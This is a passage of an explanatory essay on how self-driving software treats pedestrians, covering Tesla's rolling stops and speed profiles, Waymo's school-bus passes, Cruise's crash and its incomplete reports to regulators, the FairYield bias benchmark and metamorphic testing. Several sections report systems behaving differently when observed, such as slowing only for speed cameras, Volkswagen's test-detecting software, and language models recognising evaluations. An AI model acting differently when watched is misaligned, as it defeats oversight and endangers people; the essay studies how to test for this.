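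If each roll saves two seconds, the million approaches save about 530 hours, or more than ten hours for every person the software missed. A cost function might well score that as a net gain, even though pedestrians bear the risk of saving time for the people in the cars.

The miss rate would also vary from place to place. Low sun can blind a camera to everyone at an intersection, possibly at the same time every clear morning. The sixth condition, sufficient visibility, was meant to deal with this, but it relied on the software to detect when its own cameras were impaired. Tesla's later software faces the same difficulty, and in March 2026 NHTSA stepped up an investigation into whether it detects when glare or dust has reduced visibility. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls,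 still hitting police cars*.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from 15 months of rolling stops. This is some evidence that rolling stops rarely hurt anyone while drivers were supervising, although the feature was first released to a limited group of early users. It is little evidence of how often the cars frightened people, because most frights go unreported.

### Learning from drivers who rarely stop

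Tesla could switch off the rolling stop because it was a separate function with a list of conditions. But a year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles, partly because the software did not always stop completely or follow speed limits, Fortune (2023) reports. Then, with version 12, the company moved to a neural network trained on videos of human driving. According to Teslarati, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that the network needed more than a million clips before it began to perform well. If the network learned a bad habit from those clips, Tesla could not simply switch it off as it did the rolling stop.

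At a demonstration of version 12, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people come to a full stop at stop signs, according to InsideEVs. The figure is Tesla's own and depends on what counts as a stop. Under the recall filing, any speed from 0.1 mph upwards counted as rolling, so many drivers who had almost stopped would fail. But even if the true share of full stops were ten times as high, 19 out of 20 clips would show a driver rolling through.

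Suppose a network is trained to predict the lowest speed a driver will reach at a stop sign by minimising the average squared error. Its best prediction is the average of the lowest speeds in the training clips. If 99.5% of drivers slow to 3 mph and 0.5% stop, that average is 2.985 mph, so the network rolls through as most drivers do. If the drivers stopped properly only when a patrol car or a pedestrian was in view, a network that can tell those clips apart will learn to stop only in those situations.

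Musk said Tesla had "artificially trained" the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. The training had not fully worked by the demonstration, when the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping.

Developers can also adjust the training by choosing the examples, but giving more weight to the full stops may not be enough. In the calculation above, each full stop would have to count 199 times to match the rolling clips, and the network would still predict 1.5 mph instead of stopping. Real networks predict whole paths and need not average like this, but removing the rolling clips is safer. That leaves about 5,000 clips out of every million, and many of those drivers may have stopped because somebody was crossing. A network trained on them could learn to stop for people and ignore the sign. Developers therefore need many full stops at empty intersections,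 which human drivers seldom make.

Developers can also use penalties in reinforcement learning, where the policy practises, usually in simulation, and gains or loses points for what it does. They can deduct points whenever the car crosses the stop line without having stopped, even when the simulated street is empty. The penalty has to outweigh the time saved, and the policy may learn to avoid it without driving more safely, for example by stopping for only a hundredth of a second. Tesla uses reinforcement learning, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 'Lite' Release Notes* from June 2026, but the notes contain nothing about what it rewards or penalises.

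Developers can also leave the network as it is and check its output. If the network proposes a path that would cross the line before the car has stopped, separate code substitutes a path that stops. This works like the driving action policies in ISO 39003, and it doesn't depend on detecting pedestrians or on what the training clips contained. It does require the cameras or a map to identify the stop sign, and it needs exceptions, for example when a police officer waves the car through.

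Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on why its software does not fit a United Nations regulation on driver assistance, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans" and says the way the system chooses a path is incompatible with traditional rules-based regulations. That may be true of rules that prescribe how a system must work internally, but it isn't true of a stop sign, because anyone can measure whether the car's speed reached zero without knowing how the network chose that speed.

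### From "Assertive" to "Mad Max"

Waymo decided how assertively its whole fleet would drive, while Tesla lets each driver choose. In October 2025, Tesla added a slow driving profile called Sloth and soon afterwards brought back a fast one called Mad Max. Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another profile, according to release notes quoted by Electrek.

Tesla now offers five speed profiles, which control the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, an August 2026 article from a Chinese technology site. Tesla has removed the setting that let drivers choose a maximum speed, and its head of AI, Elluswamy, does not plan to restore it. The profiles can also change between updates. Some owners complain that Standard is too fast, while others have found Mad Max driving below the limit, so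 drivers don't really know how much risk a profile carries when they choose it.

The most worrying evidence comes from former employees who labelled videos to train the software. Carrier Management (2026) ran a Reuters investigation based partly on interviews with nine of them. One said that after Tesla introduced Mad Max, labellers regularly saw cars exceed the speed limit by 20 to 30 mph. Another described a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Five said that speeding was common in the clips and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. Two said they had seen drivers take over at the last second because the software had failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks.

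Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla didn't answer its detailed questions. Labellers see only the clips they are assigned, so their accounts can't show how common any of this is on the road. If the accounts are accurate, the danger to pedestrians is easy to estimate. Suppose a person steps out 20 metres ahead of a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 25 mph the car stops more than 5 metres short of her, while at 45 mph it hits her at about 36 mph.

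NHTSA responded mildly to Mad Max. In October 2025 the agency said it was in contact with Tesla and that the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). It had already opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. But *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the letter NHTSA sent that December to demand data from Tesla, concerns red lights, driving on the wrong side, lane use and railway crossings. It doesn't mention speeding or the profiles.

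This is hard to reconcile with the rolling-stop recall. Drivers were fully responsible then too, and had chosen the Assertive profile themselves, yet the agency held that an intentional design choice could be a defect. Drivers can see their speed on the screen, whereas the rolling stops came without warning, but that difference seems to matter little to a person on the crosswalk.

### Speed limits and speed cameras in 2026

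European regulators have been stricter. In September 2026, a Belgian road-safety group reported on its tests of the software around Brussels. The car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

Until this autumn, European drivers could set the software to exceed the limit by up to 50%, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that an update approved by the Dutch regulator cut this to 10%, and that the setting now resets to zero at the start of every trip. Germany had made the 10% cap a condition of supporting approval across the European Union. Sweden wants no margin above the limit, and France has refused to recognise the Dutch approval, citing speeding in towns. The member states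 will vote in December at the earliest.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of its FSD software to a first group of owners in the United States on 21 November. The software can now slow the car when it detects a speed camera. The driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile, according to Tesla Mag's *FSD V15*. *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, adds that if the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there.

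A car that kept to the speed limit would have little use for this feature. It makes the car's restraint depend on whether anybody can record its speed, contrary to ISO 39003's rule on driving unobserved. A regulator who measured these cars only at camera sites would also overestimate how well they keep to the limit. Cameras are often on dangerous stretches of road, so the feature may prevent some crashes, and according to the release notes, speed handling in school zones will also improve. But the car needs to slow down just as much for a pedestrian crossing half a mile beyond the camera.

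Version 15 also monitors drivers' attention less strictly in the faster profiles. This seems backwards, since a driver has less time to correct a mistake at higher speed.

### Whether the driver may choose

Some choices of driving style, such as gentle acceleration or fewer lane changes on an empty motorway, hardly affect anyone else. People also have their own styles when they drive themselves. If the software always kept to the limit, some owners would switch it off and speed by hand, perhaps more dangerously. IT之家 reports that unsuitable speed is already a common reason for drivers to take over.

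Tesla's Mad Max speed setting puts much of the risk on other people. A pedestrian gets none of the time that the driver saves, and nobody has asked her whether she minds. The usual reply, that the driver is accountable, doesn't resolve this problem. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* recounts that in August 2026, police in Parker stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone and told the driver that he was responsible, even though he blamed the software. The police were right about the ticket, but being liable to a fine doesn't entitle a driver to endanger or frighten people, and most frights never lead to a fine.

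Tesla also shares the responsibility, because it chooses which speed profiles to offer. When it offers one that speeds, its decision affects every car whose driver selects that profile, whereas a driver who speeds by pressing the accelerator decides for one car on one occasion. Tesla also has far better data than drivers do on the consequences.

A fairer arrangement would let occupants choose only among styles that a careful driver might use. They could not change how the car stops at signs, yields, leaves room for cyclists or follows the speed limit in towns, except to make it more cautious. This would allow the Sloth setting but rule out Mad Max as the labellers describe it. A 10% tolerance above the speed limit has some justification on a motorway, where keeping up with traffic may be safer, but much less in a 30 km/h zone, where the limit exists to protect people on foot.

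A robotaxi passenger isn't driving, so Tesla can't pass responsibility to him. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency will decide whether they justify an investigation.

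## School buses in Austin and the Cruise crash: how outsiders learned what the cars did

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side. Other drivers have to wait until the lights go off and the sign folds back, because the bus may hide a child who is about to walk out from in front of it. NHTSA attributes 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to drivers who illegally passed school buses, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). Almost half of those killed were pedestrians under 18.

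On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It paused, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after finding a media report about it. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA wrote that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and thought it highly likely that they had done something similar before.

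The school district in Austin, Texas, could check whether Waymos were illegally passing its buses, because all 519 have cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. It installed the cameras in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. After hearing about Atlanta, the district's police reviewed the footage and found that Waymos had been passing buses since the first week of term in August. No bus driver had reported any of these incidents to the police, Assistant Chief Travis Pickford said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

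By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district's lawyers described it in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). They demanded that the company keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30am and from 3 to 7pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, Topka, writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service during those hours.

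Waymo did agree to recall 3,067 vehicles. It announced the recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. It owned all the cars and had already updated their software between 5 and 17 November, so the recall required no further work.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further illegal passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the district's count to 24. On 19 December, an adult and a child were crossing the street when a Waymo slowed in front of them without stopping completely. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that the local television station KXAN had by then counted 22 passes on video, with children visible in seven.

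### Whether the fix worked

The district told Waymo in its November letter that five violations had happened after the company said on 5 November that updates were in place. But the update didn't reach every car until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five violations may still have had the old software. Old software can't explain the passes in December and January, because every car had the update by then.

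The violations seem to have become less frequent. The district had been recording about 1.5 a week. From 17 November to 12 January it recorded at least four in perhaps five weeks of school, or about 0.8 a week. Waymo's claim of "material improvement" is therefore plausible, though with so few cases the difference could be partly luck.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. That could be true even if the fix had sharply reduced the weekly rate of incidents, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while nearly a year had passed since.

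Outsiders can't work out the incident rate because NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a city without cameras on its buses would seldom have the evidence to issue one.

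The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The board can recommend changes but cannot enforce them (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo gave its explanation in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way.

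In a sense, the car's behavior put courtesy to the bus ahead of the children's safety. In terms of the rulebooks that nuTonomy's engineers proposed, the car's software ranked not impeding a bus above staying stopped for it, and Waymo's fix reverses that order. Each rule is sensible on its own, and a developer who tested them separately might never have noticed the conflict.

This explanation doesn't account for all the violations. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had recorded 19 violations by 20 November. The first came in August, before Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In Atlanta, schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards, according to Blad, although Reuters counted six. The cars probably passed buses for more than one reason, which would also help explain why violations continued after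 Waymo fixed this fault.

The pass on 12 January had a different cause, at least in part. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that met a bus picking up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

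The assistant made the mistake, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send the car past a bus. The car had already stopped, and waiting longer would have delayed no passenger. When the software can't tell whether a bus is loading children, the car could wait until the bus drives away. That might sometimes hold up traffic behind a parked bus, so the car would eventually need a way to get moving again. But it didn't need to request help within moments of stopping.

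Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who studies autonomous systems, told The Verge that the violations might be linked to a change in Waymo's software. She suspects the company has moved away from separate components with explicit safety rules and towards end-to-end learning, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. She said the incidents have "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". Waymo says it uses a mixture of the two approaches, and Cummings offered no internal evidence that the balance had changed.

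Her claim could still be partly right, since the fault appeared after Waymo changed how the software makes predictions. But the company describes a conflict between two identifiable aims, which can happen just as easily in software made of separate components. The pass on 12 January involved a human error unrelated to end-to-end learning. Wendy Ju, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, told The Verge that school buses are hard because drivers have to make judgement calls between different things they are supposed to do, an explanation that fits Waymo's account better.

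### Seven thousand other drivers

Waymo says it is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Human drivers do behave badly around them. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. The district has issued more than 7,000 violations in total, of which Waymo received 24, or about 0.3%.

We can learn little from that percentage without knowing how often Waymos and other cars meet a stopped bus in Austin. If Waymos made up 0.1% of the encounters, they would be about three times as likely as other cars to pass illegally, and if they made up 1%, they would be about a third as likely. Waymo has said only that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide.

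Pickford made a different comparison, saying that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. This is a little unfair to Waymo, because a fleet that drives all day meets many more buses than one commuter does. But the same software drives every car in the fleet, so a mistake by one car should be a warning about all of them. Unlike a ticketed driver, Waymo's cars improve only when its engineers find the cause and fix it. The fines can't be much of an incentive either. At the $300 per ticket that Bot Mutiny cites from Reuters, 24 tickets would cost $7,200.

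### What outsiders would have known without the cameras

Without the cameras, the public would still have had the video from Atlanta, and NHTSA would probably still have investigated. Waymo would also have known about the problem, because its own monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then drove on before the stop arm folded back. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common. The company might well have fixed the fault and recalled the software without pressure from Austin.

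But outsiders would have had little way of knowing that the violations continued after the fix. No bus driver had reported the earlier ones, and there were no crash reports because nobody was hurt. Waymo could have truthfully told regulators that it had found and corrected a fault, and neither parents nor the district could have shown that the fix was not enough.

The cameras had been filming Waymos since August, but the district's police understood what was happening only when the Atlanta video prompted them to look. The ticketing process also helped, because it produces a dated record that is based on a legal standard and kept by people who don't work for Waymo. Software sends suspected violations to BusPatrol, the company that runs the cameras, and its staff filter them before the police decide whether to issue a citation.

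The Verge suggests that Austin may have so many recorded violations partly because it has many cameras. If so, violations may also be happening in cities that have no record of them.

### How a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman 20 feet

In San Francisco two years earlier, the most important recording belonged to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. At about 9:30pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing near Fifth and Market Streets against the signal. A human driver hit her, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and fled. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over towards the side of the road with her underneath.

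Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its response, and published the firm's report in January 2024 together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi's software misread the situation at several points:

1. It detected the woman as she walked across its lane and predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived, so it kept accelerating from the traffic light. She did leave its lane, but then stopped in the next one, in front of the other car.
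2. After the other car hit her, the software lost track of her as a pedestrian. The robotaxi braked only just before it struck her, at nearly 19 mph.
3. It stopped and registered a collision, but classified it as an impact from the side. The software was designed to stay put after a frontal collision, and to pull out of traffic after some less serious ones.
4. It therefore drove forward about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph. A camera on its side showed her legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person.
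5. It stopped when it detected a problem with the movement of its wheels. It still had not recognised that she was underneath.

The first impact may have been hard to avoid once the other driver hit the pedestrian, although a careful driver might have held back while she was still in the road ahead. The dragging is much harder to excuse. A human driver who hit a person and then lost sight of her would suspect that she was under the car. Cruise's software detected a pedestrian, lost her and registered a collision within a few seconds, but it didn't combine these signals. It applied a rule for clearing the road, which is usually considerate to other drivers, when the only safe action was to stay still.

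In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met NHTSA on the day after the crash. Yet in its statement to journalists, Cruise said the car had braked hard to reduce the impact but did not mention the dragging. The company also showed some journalists a video that ended when the car first stopped.

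In meetings with NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials, Cruise employees tried to play the full video and relied on it to show what had happened. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them the car had dragged the woman. The DMV said the video it saw in its meeting ended when the car first stopped. It learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full footage from Cruise about ten days after the crash.

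Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written crash reports to NHTSA. That omission is worse than what happened in the meetings, because a connection problem could not explain it.

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Its reasons included the danger from the cars and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise's chief executive resigned the following month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

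Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to submitting a false written report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. The admission deserves more weight than the finding of a law firm that Cruise was paying, though the firm looked at a wider range of people and conversations.

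Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500, bringing the three penalties to about $2.1 million. The suspension must have cost it far more. Suspension is probably the stronger deterrent for other companies, but in this case it happened only because an agency obtained the complete video.

### What companies now have to report

NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. When Cruise filed its false report, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report after ten days. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report a crash in which a vulnerable road user is hit, someone dies or needs hospital treatment, or an airbag goes off. Companies report less serious crashes monthly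 if they cause more than $1,000 of property damage.

Waymo told NHTSA about the collision with the child in Santa Monica the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The order did not require Waymo to report any of the Austin passes, because none involved a crash. The order covers a car that brushes a pedestrian at 2 mph but not one that speeds past a bus and just misses a child.

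Since 1 July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself, even if it doesn't crash. The company has to pass the notice on to the DMV, which can investigate and restrict or suspend the company's permit. Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no fine of its own. The officers in San Bruno who pulled over the Waymo for an illegal U-turn could have issued one if the law had been in effect.

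This is an improvement, especially if the DMV looks for patterns across the notices. A single failure to yield may not deserve a penalty, but 50 at similar crosswalks would suggest a fault in the driving policy. However, an officer has to know about the violation first. In one week, Geoffrey Fowler filmed more than a dozen Waymos failing to yield at a crosswalk where no officer seems to have been standing.

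Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers disclosure failures like Cruise's. Under section 24, a company responsible for self-driving vehicles commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide required safety information. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years under section 25 if the offence is connected to a death or serious injury. Senior managers can also be liable, but taking reasonable precautions and exercising due diligence is a defence.

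The reference to withheld information matters because much of what Cruise told officials was true but incomplete. A regulator who had asked for a full account of the crash would not have to prove that the company lied. But the government does not plan to have the whole system running until the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how the courts will interpret these offences. They also apply only to information that a company has been required to provide, so they will help reveal near misses only if regulators ask for them.

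### What stays in the company's logs

These rules still don't cover most bad treatment of pedestrians and cyclists. If a Waymo passes 60 centimetres from a cyclist, or rolls towards a woman on a crossing until she steps back, the car's sensors record it, but people who weren't there may never find out. CNN found incidents through complaints in public records, but most people do not complain.

Regulators would have trouble defining a near miss for a reporting rule. Requiring a report whenever a car came within two seconds of hitting somebody would encourage companies to make their cars wait longer, which is good, but also to overestimate how many seconds there were. The rule would also miss cases where the car never detected the pedestrian.

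A failure to yield is easier to define, and Austin's bus cameras offer a model for recording it. A city could put cameras at a few dozen crosswalks, use software to find cars that drove past a waiting pedestrian, and have a person check each case. It could count human drivers' failures to yield in the same way, which would provide the comparison that the bus footage lacks. The cameras would also film everyone who walked past, so the city would need to delete most of the footage quickly and obscure faces in the rest.

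Fear is the hardest to record. A camera can show a pedestrian jumping back, but not a parent's decision to stop letting a child walk to school alone. Researchers would have to ask people about that, including those who no longer use the crossing.

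## Testing that conduct does not depend on who is crossing or who is watching

A city that filmed its crosswalks could work out how often cars yield there, but an average can hide differences in how a car treats different people. Suppose a car yields to 60% of people in wheelchairs and 98% of everyone else. If one pedestrian in 20 uses a wheelchair, the car still yields to about 96% of pedestrians overall. The average also wouldn't reveal whether a car yields more often when a police car is parked nearby.

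Testers can look for both faults with an invariance test. They change one feature that should not matter, such as the pedestrian's skin colour or the presence of a witness, and check that the car's behaviour stays the same.

### Whom human drivers stop for

Human drivers would fail such a test. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 American study by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, which found that drivers were less likely to yield to Black pedestrians than to white ones, and that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer as a result. Other research it cites found that a pedestrian's age and gender affect whether drivers yield, and that drivers yield more often to people who smile at them.

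A fairly small bias can cause a delay of that size. If half of drivers yield, an average of one car passes before one stops. If 43% yield, the average is 1.3, so the wait is about a third longer. Yoldas and colleagues point out that people who wait longer may become impatient and cross in more dangerous gaps in traffic, which makes the bias a safety problem as well as insulting.

A driving policy trained on recordings of these drivers could copy their bias even if nobody labelled the pedestrians by race, because the cameras record what the pedestrians look like.

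### One scene with different pedestrians

Some researchers want to use large language models, or vision-language models that can also interpret images, to make driving decisions. These models have learned a great deal of everyday knowledge that nobody would have to program, but they have also learned prejudices. Yoldas and colleagues built a benchmark called FairYield to find out whether those prejudices affect yielding.

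The researchers started with 23,812 street images, each with one labelled pedestrian, from three public collections. They picked 3,346 in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. A vision-language model described each scene in words. The researchers removed any mention of the pedestrian's gender and discarded descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 text scenarios.

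The "All Else Being Equal" test added a personal characteristic to each scenario and left the rest unchanged. For gender, this produced four versions of every scene, with the pedestrian female, male, of unclear gender or not described. The test did the same for ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone and wealth, and for some combinations. Four language models then had to decide whether the car should stop.

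The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 showed the largest differences of any model. It stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text did not state their gender, but only 61% when it described them as female, so the added word changed the decision in at least about 980 of the 3,157 scenes. When the text described the pedestrian as paralysed, the model stopped only 10% of the time.

Qwen-3 may have taken "paralysed" to mean that the person would not move. That would be a bad reason to drive on, since the rest of the text described somebody trying to cross, but it would be more a mistake about movement than a prejudice. That mistake can't explain why the model was also unusually unlikely to yield to people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD. The extra wording itself wasn't the problem either, because Qwen-3 yielded most often to people described as able-bodied, nondisabled, "normal"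 or of unclear disability status.

The other three models varied far less. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every disability label except "paralysed", for which it stopped 95% of the time. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men, but less often for some age and disability labels. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, nearly always stopped. It stopped slightly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones, but the differences were about half a percentage point, or about 16 scenes out of 3,157. The researchers made many comparisons, so a few differences of that size could be due to chance.

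The scoring method may also distort the results, because it records only whichever answer, yes or no, had the higher probability. A word that lowers the probability of stopping from 51% to 49% reverses the decision, while a word that lowers it from 99% to 60% has no effect on the score. The gap between 92% and 61% may therefore exaggerate how much the word "female" influenced Qwen-3, and the steady results of the other models may hide some influence. A developer who runs this test should compare the probabilities as well as the decisions.

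### Testing with pictures

It is much harder to photograph the same street at the same moment with a different person in it, so Yoldas and colleagues tested vision-language models for "Self-Consistency" on all 23,812 images. They asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross, and whether the car had to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked it separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics appeared to be. A consistent model would always answer that the car should stop, whoever was crossing.

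None of the four models stopped reliably, even though each had already accepted that the car needed to stop. Typical stopping rates ranged from about 1% for LLaVA-NeXT to about 30% for Qwen-3-VL. This failure is more basic than bias and would rule out all four as drivers.

Stopping rates also differed between groups. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it classed as fair-skinned and none of those it classed as very dark-skinned. But some other differences did not match familiar prejudices. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of women and 28% of men, and SPHINX stopped for 20% of people it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as white.

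These results are weaker evidence than the text results. If a model infers a person's ethnicity partly from the surrounding street, an apparent difference between ethnic groups may be a difference between streets. The researchers acknowledge that the scene may influence this test and want to find a way to apply the stricter test to images. Developers with a good simulator could already do this by rendering the same scene with a different pedestrian.

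FairYield does not show that any self-driving car on the road is biased. Nearly all the models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They were general-purpose models, given no examples of good driving, and they responded to single images or short texts. A real car tracks a pedestrian over time and has other software that may make it stop, but that software can also be biased. Martim Brandão, one of the researchers, had earlier found that pedestrian detectors miss some groups more often than others. A test that starts from a written description assumes the car has already detected the person, so only a test of the whole car would catch bias in both detection and the decision to yield.

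The researchers suggest removing personal details from descriptions before a model makes a driving decision. This seems sensible, because the models tended to yield more often without these details, and the model that wrote the descriptions mentioned gender 258 times unprompted. But if the description omits that a pedestrian is on crutches, the car may set off before she has finished crossing. Developers could withhold that detail from the part of the software that decides whether to yield and still use it to predict how long she will need.

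### A car that recognised its test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the emissions controls fully during them. In those tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory, so its wheels turn while its steering wheel hardly moves. The software identified a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

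Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The laboratory test had not revealed it because Volkswagen knew the procedure, which was always the same.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise the test, but a driving policy could learn to do so by accident. If developers keep retraining a car until it stops for every dummy at one proving ground, it may learn to stop reliably only for dummies at that proving ground.

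Researchers have found that some AI language models can recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. Nobody appears to have shown this for a self-driving car. The closest example is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which Tesla designed to slow down for speed cameras. The company's earlier rolling-stop feature similarly worked only when the software detected nobody nearby.

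### Adding a police car to the scene

Engineers can already check that irrelevant changes make no difference by using metamorphic testing. This method is useful when testers can't specify the correct output for every scene but know how the outputs for two related scenes should compare. *MarMot* (2023) gives the example of a program that identifies what is in a picture. The tester runs it on the original picture and again on a slightly brighter version, and the two answers should be almost the same.

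*DeepTest* (2017) applied this to neural networks that steer. The researchers changed the lighting or weather in road images, or blurred them, and checked whether the steering angle stayed about the same. They allowed variation within the errors that the network made on the original images, because requiring identical angles would have produced many false alarms.

To test whether an observer affects yielding, a developer could start with a simulated scene in which a pedestrian waits at a zebra crossing and the car stops for her, then add a cue that indicates only that somebody might be watching. The car should start braking at about the same distance, stop in the same place and wait as long as before.

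Adding an object also changes the scene in other ways, because a parked police car takes up space and may hide a child. A fair test therefore compares it with something equally large:

| Added to the scene | Version to compare it with |
|---|---|
| An empty police car, parked with its lights off | A plain car of the same size in the same place |
| A bystander filming the crossing | The same bystander holding a cup |
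| A test-track marking painted on the road | A patch of plain paint of the same size |

If the self-driving car brakes earlier for the police car than for the plain one, a difference in size can't be the reason. The comparison also controls for flaws in the simulated images, as long as both versions have them.

Developers can generate some kinds of test automatically. *AutoMT* (2025) describes software that extracts relations of this kind from traffic rules, and three experts rated how well the relations matched the rules. But most traffic rules don't mention who is watching, so someone would have to write the observer tests by hand.

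An important weakness of metamorphic testing is that a car can pass by being consistently bad. *MarMot* notes that satisfying the relation doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. A car that never yields would pass every test in the table, so a regulator would also have to set a minimum yielding rate.

### When the car's behaviour should change

Some changes to a scene should affect how the car drives, and others should not. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) covers both kinds. The car should slow down when the scene changes from day to night, or when the tester adds a vehicle in front of it. But if it is already steering around an obstacle, its steering should stay the same when the tester adds other road users.

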